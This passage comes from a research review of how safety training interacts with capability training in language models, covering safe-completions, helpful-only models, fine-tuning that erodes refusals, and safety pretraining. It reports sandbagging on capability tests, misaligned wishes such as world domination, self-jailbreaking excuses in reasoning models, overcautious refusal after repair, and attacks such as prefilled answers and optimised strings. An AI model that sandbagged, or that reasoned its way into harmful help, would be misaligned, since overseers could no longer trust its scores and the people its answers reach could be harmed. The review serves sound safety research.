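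To compare this method with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers also judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each answer.

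| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe-completions | Refusal-trained answer more helpful | Safe-completion answer more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety was slightly lower on malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity.

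Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with general safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point without telling the user anything they had asked for. OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illegal acts to allow general information, which widened the range of answers that count as safe. The human ratings are stronger evidence because the reviewers applied their own standards.

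Safe-completions are hard to describe as removal. To refuse, a model only has to recognise a risky request, but to give safe partial help it has to work out which details would enable harm and write something useful without them. That takes knowledge of the subject and judgement about consequences, and penalties for harmful answers cannot supply either. The fourth claim in the subtractive assumption, that safe behaviour needs no skill the model lacks, is therefore weakest for safe-completions.

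The claim still partly holds. The SFT examples came from a reasoning model that could already write them when given the policy. Much of the training therefore taught the model to do by default what it could already do with instructions, and RL then refined that behavior. A weaker model might have lacked this ability. Yuan and colleagues found the method especially well suited to stronger models such as GPT-5, which suggests that safe help depends on general capability in a way that plain refusal does not.

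### Whether an intact helpful model lies beneath the refusals

If safety training only adds refusals, a helpful-only model should be the same assistant without the refusals. In 2026, researchers tested this on five models that comply with most harmful requests. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and the other two were versions of Qwen, including one named Jinx.

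Each model differed from the ordinary assistant in more than its lack of refusals. Jinx showed broad misalignment, meaning harmful attitudes on subjects unrelated to the requests it had learned to accept. It suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed such misalignment far less often, and mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier OpenAI study, reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, and attributes this to the helpful-only training.

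Other problems varied from model to model. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. When it complied, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards, as did Jinx. Most of the models went along with users' delusions. Most also kept helping with harmful requests when their standing instructions told them to refuse, although they followed other instructions.

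Opus 4.5 is the most awkward case for capability testing. Models were given simple arithmetic and told that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the released version, and in its reasoning it put the goal ahead of accuracy. The released version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, so part of the gap may reflect suspicion of the test rather than honesty. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

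Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how most of these models were made, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training them to comply with harmful requests produced many of the same problems. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful material with the same amount of harmless data. These models still refused most harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the problems.

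The retrained models also became less warm. In one test, a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked an unrelated question. Ordinary assistants almost always offered sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models answered only the question. Standing instructions to be compassionate brought back some of the sympathy, so the models could still express it but no longer did so by default.

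The researchers reduced several of these problems with character training. They wrote a description of a coherent assistant that helps with everything but is otherwise well behaved, and trained the models on questions about this assistant as well as on compliance. In some versions they added documents describing the character. The models became less misaligned and easier to steer, and they rarely expressed regret.

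A likely reason is that an example of compliance doesn't show why the model complied. A model that learns to help with a crime could infer that it is obedient, that it is malicious, or that it has failed to live up to its values. Inferring malice would explain Jinx's wish to rule the world, and inferring failure would explain the regret. A description of the character gives the model a less harmful explanation for the same behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* warns that a model could draw the same kind of inference from overly cautious rules.

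After character training, the models still often went along with delusions. Those trained on the added documents sandbagged more than either the ordinary assistants or the other helpful-only versions. A few sandbagged without an assigned goal, after inventing one such as avoiding the loss of their knowledge. Some also described themselves as ordinary, harmless assistants when asked.

Experiments on base models are further evidence against the idea that a refusing model is a purely helpful model with refusals added on top. The researchers trained several open base models only on harmless conversations about maths. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some often refused harmful requests, although none of these conversations taught them to. Their pretraining text may have included conversations in which earlier assistants refused. Training base models to comply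 with harmful requests often caused more misalignment than training finished assistants to do so.

These results are consistent with the evidence that knowledge survives safety training, since the Llama models kept their chemistry scores whether or not they refused. But tests also measure a model's character and willingness to try, and these changed along with the refusals. Before using a helpful-only model to find out what a released model could do, a developer has to check the helpful-only model for remaining refusals and sandbagging. Otherwise, a low score could mean that it was withholding the skill too.

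## What later capability training does to earlier safety training

Models usually go on learning after safety training, as companies fine-tune them for their own purposes and developers teach them to reason at length. The third claim in the subtractive assumption is that harmful behaviour, once removed, stays removed through this further training. Researchers test this by teaching a safety-trained model something harmless and then giving it harmful requests again. The model often stops refusing, but it mostly keeps its ability to recognise harm, which makes much of the damage easy to repair.

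### How little harmless training it takes

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when nobody wanted it to (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites later work in which fewer than 100 training steps on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The losses Li and Kim measured after training Llama models on general instructions are consistent with these findings.

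More safety training beforehand gives little protection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of two assistant models extra training on 256 or 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned every copy on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Before | 100 examples | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
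|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

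In Llama, some of this is general damage from heavy training. The released version's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The effect on safety is clearer in Qwen, which lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 64%.

Carefully selecting the harmless data helps only a little. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but Llama still answered 53% to 71% of the harmful prompts after training on them, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) finds that harmless examples weaken safety when they shift the model's boundary between refusing and complying.

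LoRA protected both models well at first, but it is not reliable. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, training on 100 school maths problems raised a small Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 out of 5 with LoRA, and to 3.42 when all the weights could change. A small Llama model's score stayed at about 1.1 with LoRA and rose to 1.38 without it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the same kind of maths.

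### Models that reason their way out of safety

Training in reasoning can undo refusals in a different way. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on maths, science or code. They compared each with a safety-trained model from before the reasoning training, using the 313 harmful prompts in StrongReject. The earlier models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, and the reasoning models gave them to 60% to 95%. The same thing had happened to the reasoning models in the Safety Tax study.

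These rates overstate how dangerous the answers were. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, a threshold that includes answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one relevant detail. They applied the same standard to the earlier models, though, so the increase is real.

Nobody was trying to trick the models. In many cases a model recognised that a request was harmful and then found an excuse to help. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B noted that this was a serious crime, then speculated that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and gave a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found six kinds of excuse:

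- The user has good intentions.
- The situation is hypothetical.
- Helping could have a good outcome, such as learning how to dissuade a friend.
- The act might be legal where the user lives.
- The answer is for education.
- The answer is for a story.

The first three were among the most common in a sample of 100 cases from five models. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 models' training data for typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none, so the models did not copy the excuses from that data.

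In more than 85% of these cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. Three of the reasoning models were also right 95% to 99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them to label the StrongReject prompts as safe or unsafe. The models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer reliably refused them.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses caused the harmful answers by measuring s1.1-7B's internal activity along two directions, one linked to compliance and the other to the perceived harmfulness of a request. After an excuse, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 on average and the harmfulness measure fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, both measures barely changed. Pushing the activity back up along the harmfulness direction after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

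This helps explain why Jiang and colleagues could make DeepSeek's models much safer by skipping their reasoning. Without a chain of thought, a model can't generate justifications for complying with a harmful request. But self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, and s1.1-7B was already more inclined to comply before it began to reason.

### Restoring refusals with 50 examples

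Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples. They did the same with a Llama 3 model. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Test | s1.1-7B | With safety examples | Llama 3 8B, reasoning | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongReject, with the start of a harmful answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
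| WildJailbreak, varied attempts to get past refusals | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen-based model kept its scores on maths and science. The examples made it less compliant, but in about 37% of its safe answers, the reasoning still included an excuse for complying before the model refused.

Fifty examples restored refusals of plain harmful requests but worked less well against disguised ones. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples reduced Llama's WildJailbreak rate only to 21.4%, so more examples of the same kind would probably not solve the problem. Yong and Bach did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. They could refuse many, since s1.1-7B became far too cautious after Xie and colleagues trained it on ten refusals.

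### An audit of six kinds of behaviour

Safety training teaches more than refusing harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also tested toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy and willingness to admit ignorance. It compared five ordinary assistant models with ten reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models were trained by SFT on worked reasoning, three by RL, and four by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. The table shows averages, with toxicity scored out of 100.

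| Measure | Assistants | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Questions about events after training refused | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

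Each method made different things worse. The SFT models refused far more questions but also produced more than twice as much toxic text, so they had not simply become more or less cautious. Even after seeing three examples of how to protect personal details, they revealed such details 83% of the time, compared with 22% for the assistants and 5% for the distilled models. A developer who checked only privacy would conclude that distillation had improved safety, even though it had made something else worse.

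Kini and colleagues report results on harmful requests only for distilled models, whose share of safe answers fell from about 80% to 20%. The audit therefore cannot show which method best preserves refusals. The groups are also small and contain models of different sizes, so the training method may explain little of any modest difference between them.

Kini and colleagues suggest that these failures follow from how far training moves a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. On toxicity prompts, the divergence was 474 for a 1.5-billion-parameter SFT model, 357 for a distilled one and 346 for an RL one. The distilled and RL models had drifted about equally far, but average toxicity rose by 3 points with distillation and by 14 with RL. A large drift is a reason to test a model again, but it does not show which behaviours have changed or by how much.

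The total drift of a reasoning model has two parts:

drift of reasoning and answer = drift of reasoning + average drift of the answer given the reasoning

Later capability training can greatly change the chains of thought a model writes without changing how it responds to any given chain of thought. Self-jailbreaking partly fits this pattern, because a chain of thought that ends with an excuse leads naturally to a harmful answer.

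### The case that reinforcement learning keeps safety intact

Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon are more hopeful about RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Their paper, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argues that this training can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

Their theory treats an answer as following one of a limited number of paths. Each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of success and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. Ideal RL with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The average safety then changes by

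Cov(s, w) / average of w

where Cov(s, w) is the covariance, which is positive if safer paths tend to succeed more often and negative if they tend to succeed less often. If safety and success are independent, it is zero and safety does not change. One way to meet this condition is a reward of zero outside the target task, so that every answer to a harmful request earns the same.

This is the same ideal formula that predicts no alignment tax, and it has the same weakness of not accounting for the weights a real model shares across tasks. Because of those shared weights, learning maths can change how the model answers harmful requests, even when training gives no reward on those requests.

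When independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove that safety can change by at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between the old and new distributions. This limit can be very loose. Suppose a share q of the paths succeeds. With a weak KL penalty like theirs (β was 0.0001 or 0.001), ideal training moves almost all the probability to the successful paths, and the limit is √(1/q − 1). If half the paths succeed, the limit is 1, which is no constraint, because safety only ranges from 0 to 1. Even if 90% succeed, the limit is 33 percentage points.

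The experiments therefore matter more than the theory. Cho and colleagues compared six RL models and two SFT models with the models they were trained from, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. RL lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8 points.

Two of the six models in the RL average had little safety to lose. They came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest prompt set before RL. After RL, the harmful-answer rate fell in those two models and rose in the other four, mostly slightly. The fairest comparison is between three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a safety-trained assistant.

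| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, Q-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| After RL on maths | 82.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% | 12% |
| OpenThinker-32B (SFT) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 27.5% | 33% |
| s1.1-32B (SFT) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 50.3% | 45% |

RL did far less damage than SFT, but it still raised the number of harmful answers to the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts from 99 to 157, an increase too large to be due to chance. RL also taught this model very little. After RL, it answered one more of the 30 AIME24 questions correctly, while the SFT models answered 12 and 14 more. The results show that RL can leave safety mostly intact when it barely changes the model's skill.

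### What separates the two sets of results

Cho and colleagues gave the RL and SFT models the same safety tests, so the choice of test cannot explain the gap. How much each model learned explains only part of the gap. OpenThinker gained slightly more skill than s1.1-32B but lost much less safety, so a developer's choice of data or settings must matter too.

RL probably has an advantage over SFT because the model learns from its own answers, known as on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL preserves earlier abilities better than SFT at the same level of performance on a new task. Many models could solve the new task, and RL tends to find one close to the starting point, while SFT can end up far away. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), how far the models drifted from their starting point, measured on the new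 task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much they forgot.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's advantage to the data rather than to other features of RL. SFT on answers the model wrote once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting, but forgetting fell greatly when the model rewrote the answers at every pass through the data. These two studies mainly concern forgotten skills and knowledge, so applying their findings to refusals is only a plausible inference.

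Several losses of safety that appear to come from RL may have come from imitation instead. Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron model as trained only with RL, but they note that it started from a distilled DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, one of the three RL models in Kini and colleagues' audit, also started from a distilled DeepSeek model. Both models could have lost their safety before RL began.

UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RL on about 47,000 maths problems, is a stronger counterexample. It was among the models that gave harmful answers to at least 60% of StrongReject prompts. But Yong and Bach give its starting point only as "Qwen3", which could mean either the assistant or the base model, so this evidence is not conclusive either. A decisive test would use RL to bring a safe assistant up to s1.1's level in maths and then measure its refusals.

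### How curvature could steer training into unsafe directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes that harmless training can start out pointing away from the directions in weight space that matter for safety and then bend towards them. If there are only a few such directions in a space with billions of dimensions, a random change of weights will almost never point along them, so this bending might explain how harmless training can still affect safety.

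A toy model with two weights shows how. Suppose the new task improves when weight a increases, and safety depends on weight b. At the start, changing b does nothing for the task, so training leaves it alone. But suppose that a higher b becomes useful as a grows. After training for a short time t, a has moved by about t. The push on b is then κ·a, where κ measures how strongly the two weights interact, so b has moved by about

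κt²/2

Safety is at its best at the starting point, so the loss grows with the square of the movement in b. If K is the sensitivity of safety to b, the loss is

½ · K · (κt²/2)² = Kκ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. Safety therefore seems stable at first and then falls quickly, even though nothing sudden has happened.

The paper proves a general version of this result under three conditions. Safety must be very sensitive to changes along a few directions, training must start out almost perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the task must bend the training path towards them. The fourth-power law holds only early in training, and the proof assumes that the starting model is perfectly safe.

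If this account is right, removing the unsafe part of the first update or avoiding a fixed list of directions will not work for long. The developer would have to keep checking which directions matter. Sun and colleagues do refresh their list during training, but they use it to protect skills from safety updates rather than to protect safety from capability updates.

The experiments only partly support the account. They confirm that safety is sensitive to a small number of directions. When all the weights could change, data that did more damage usually moved the weights further along those directions. But the researchers did not measure the curvature term, which would have taken too much computing power, and a straight path into the sensitive directions would have given the same result. Movement along those directions also failed to predict damage under LoRA. The paper describes the loss of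 safety as unavoidable under its conditions, but the small Llama model stayed safe after LoRA training on maths, which suggests that those conditions do not always hold.

### How safety could survive inside but stop working

Guo and colleagues start from the same observation about sensitive directions but ask what breaks inside the model. They propose that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its existing recognition of harm to refusal. They call this connection routing, and argue that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts it near the output but leaves the recognition intact.

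Researchers compared each layer's sensitivity before and after training on 100 harmless examples. In one part of the final layer, sensitivity for refusals rose 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also estimated how strongly each layer favoured the first word of a refusal over the first word of a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger.

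Guo and colleagues then copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. The result doesn't establish that, because copying this activity would restore almost all of the preference whichever layers had been damaged. The final layer's activity contains the results of all the earlier layers, and only the conversion into word probabilities comes after it.

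The repair experiments are better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. As in Xie and colleagues' experiment, ten examples are too few to have taught the model what is harmful. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This result is weaker evidence, because even a base model tends to continue a refusal started for it.

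The curvature and routing accounts are compatible, since curvature could explain why harmless training moves the sensitive weights and broken routing could explain why so few examples repair the result. If curvature is the main problem, developers need to protect safety throughout training, but if routing is, they can repair it afterwards. Self-jailbreaking also leaves the model's recognition of harm intact, but the failure happens over several sentences of reasoning, so a repair aimed at the first word of the answer could miss it.

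### Holding alignment in place with a KL penalty

Developers can also try to prevent the damage while the model is learning. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared ways of doing this with a small set of examples of good behaviour. One was to train on

task loss + λ · KL divergence from the starting model on the alignment prompts

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual KL penalty in RL applies to the prompts the model is training on, such as maths problems, and does not directly constrain its answers to anything else. This one applies to the prompts where the developer wants behaviour to stay the same.

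In one experiment, Gemma 2B was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user suggested an answer and asked for confirmation. The suggestion was always correct, so the model's response always confirmed it. After training, the model was better at maths, but it also began to confirm false statements about maths, capital cities and medicine, even when it could answer correctly if asked directly.

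In the other experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour on other topics. Although the training data was harmful, the experiment tests the same ability to confine what a model learns.

Adding those examples to the medical training data did not help unless they were given more weight, and then the model learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of learning and good behaviour. In the maths experiment, the KL penalty also did well, but removing the part of each update that conflicted with the alignment data did best. The maths results varied a lot between six runs, so their ranking is uncertain.

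The penalty probably worked better because it preserves the model's probabilities for every possible next word, while an added example trains the model towards one particular answer. But every method still involved some trade-off, and protection did not spread far. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with mistakes on that topic, while corrections about capital cities had no such effect.

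This limited reach may explain why added examples failed here but worked for Yong and Bach. Their 50 examples showed a model refusing harmful requests, and their main test used the same kind of request. Azarbal and colleagues deliberately used examples that did not cover the situations they tested. They did not measure refusals of harmful requests, so how well the KL penalty would preserve those refusals is still untested.

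### What developers need to protect when they add skills

A developer who teaches a safe model something new cannot assume that it will still refuse harmful requests. The third claim fails for ordinary SFT in small and medium-sized open models and has only partial support for RL. The model usually keeps its ability to recognise harm, so the developer mainly has to restore the link between recognition and refusal. This takes tens of examples for plain requests, and adding them to the new training data avoids creating an unsafe intermediate version. If the model reasons before it answers, the examples should probably include reasoning that ends in a refusal.

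Refusal examples may not stop a model from leaking personal details, agreeing with mistakes or answering questions beyond its knowledge. For each of these behaviours, the developer needs prompts close to the situations that matter, either as training examples or for a KL penalty. Disguised harmful requests also need their own examples, because Yong and Bach's models, repaired with plain requests, still gave harmful answers to at least a fifth of disguised ones.

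After training, developers need to test what the model does, with its reasoning switched on if people will use it that way. Asking it to label requests as safe or unsafe would miss the problem, because models that labeled almost all requests correctly still gave harmful answers to most of the same requests. The tests should also include harmless requests, in case the safety repair has made the model refuse too much. Developers may need less repair if they teach safety earlier, since some models that learn it in mid-training keep it through later training.

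## What changes when safety is taught before the skills are complete

Most of the experiments so far added safety to a model that already had its skills, or added skills to a model that was already safe. A smaller group of studies teaches both together earlier, during pretraining or mid-training. Mid-training continues next-word prediction on selected data before the model becomes an assistant. Researchers hope that safety learned this way will reduce the model's skills less and survive later training better. The results are promising on both counts, though most methods still need safety training at the end.

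### The first attempts

Korbak and colleagues scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences, and trained models to predict text given its score, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Sam, Goyal and colleagues note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) that these models produced less toxic text than models corrected by fine-tuning. However, Korbak's models had only about 100 million parameters.

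Maini and colleagues changed the training text in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web pages for risk and rewrote the moderately unsafe ones to keep the facts and explain the dangers. They turned the worst pages into educational articles and conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a special marker throughout harmful text. When the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and drops those after which the model assigns the marker a high probability. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

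### When to start

Maini and colleagues used the altered text from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues tested whether waiting would be better. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, maths, code and synthetic text, and added the safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before the safety material was added, each model saw only text rated as safe.

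| Safety material starts | Average of seven skill tests | School maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 37.2% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Never | 36.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

Starting safety training early did not reduce skill. Scores were slightly higher, which Sam and colleagues attribute to the quality of the synthetic text. Rewriting pages also keeps facts that filtering would remove, which may be why the trivia scores differ most.

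The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that first saw it after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both as base models and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school maths, starting at 20% worked best. The base model that never saw the safety material was the least safe, so filtering out harmful text was less effective than explaining it. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

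Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a general grasp of language before safety training can teach it more than shallow cues. A model that starts safety training earlier also sees more safety text, but the amount alone can't explain why the middle start times did best. If they are right, the idea that skills should come first is partly true, but a model one-fifth of the way through pretraining is still far from a finished assistant.

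### Documents about how AI behaves

Pretraining text also includes a great deal about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences what a model does when it acts as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. For another, they added documents in which the AI acts badly. The additions made up about 1% of the training text. For a third model, they filtered out most text about AI.

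The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
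| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AI acts badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AI acts well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered the same situations as the questions in the first column, so those scores could partly reflect memory. The second column is better evidence because Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for those questions. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no preference. The good examples seem to have given the model a preference rather than removed a strong bad one. This fits the earlier finding that base models barely favour harmless tasks over harmful ones.

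All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The early difference lasted through this training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. In a separate test, however, the good examples did not stop narrow training on harmful data from causing broader misalignment.

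Teaching safety early lowered the average score on seven tests by 2 to 4 points, about as much as some of the better remedies applied after a model has learned its skills. The model given good examples throughout pretraining averaged 45%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. It followed instructions just as well but scored 55% rather than 66% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

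Another model saw the documents only in the last billion tokens of base-model training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many documents throughout. Its average skill score was 47%. A developer could therefore get nearly all the benefit by adding the documents to a finished base model, which has already learned most of its skills, but would have to do so before training it to be an assistant.

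### Safety judgements inside the text

Pretraining only on safe text can fail to avoid the problem. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A sentence saying that a drug leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but a sentence that starts from heart failure and names a drug to cause it counts as harmful.

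Researchers removed every sentence of the harmful kind and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. When they supplied the first word of an answer, the model still answered 31% of the harmful questions, and after fine-tuning on safe questions it answered 43%. It had learned the facts in one direction but could use them in the other. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73% to 54%, because in this world the knowledge needed to cause harm was the same knowledge that made the model useful.

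Li and colleagues therefore left the facts in the training data and taught the model to check its own output. They split real web text into segments of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category for unsafe segments. They inserted each label after its segment and ended the document after any unsafe segment. A model trained on such text learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. This targets the later part of an answer, where ordinary refusal training is weak.

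They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with and without these reflections, and then fine-tuned them as assistants, again with and without reflections. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer. In the second, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

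| Reflections included in | Start of answer supplied | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Before any fine-tuning, the reflections reduced the share of harmful prompts that the base model completed from 9.9% to 2.9%. But they gave no protection under these two attacks once the model had learned from assistant conversations that contained no reflections. Post-training achieved most of the reduction, and pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. The average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell only from 47.6% to 46.8%, and instruction following improved slightly.

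Later fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 7%, but this result depended on the developer keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues mixed 30 of their own examples into the new data and started every answer with the marker that opens a reflection. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%. After fine-tuning on harmless maths, the rate was 21% without the measures and zero with both.

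### One schema for maths problems and risky requests

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in treating safety as a skill. It argues that a safe answer and a correct answer take the same kind of thinking. Helping someone recover an account requires knowledge of how logins work and whether each step keeps the owner in control. A model can use the same knowledge to recognize a request that would let an intruder in.

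They turned this into training data for Qwen3 base models in five steps:

1. They collected about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them harmless (general instructions, maths and factual questions) and 23% harmful. A quarter of the harmful prompts hid the request behind role-play, fiction or coded language.
2. The base model wrote a short document about each prompt with seven fields: task, core goal, relevant knowledge, key constraints, possible consequences, best feasible path and verification.
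3. The same model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, with the document in front of it.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the results for accuracy, coherence and agreement with a reference answer. Prompts without an acceptable result got up to three more rounds of attempts.
5. The base model trained once on everything that passed, about 367,000 records and 200 million tokens, by ordinary next-word prediction.

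For a maths problem, the "best feasible path" is the solution strategy and "verification" is a way to check the mathematics. For a request to steal someone's login details, the "possible consequences" include the loss of privacy, and the "best feasible path" is legitimate account recovery. When asked how to give someone bruises, the model reasoned that this would be assault, declined, and offered to help resolve the conflict.

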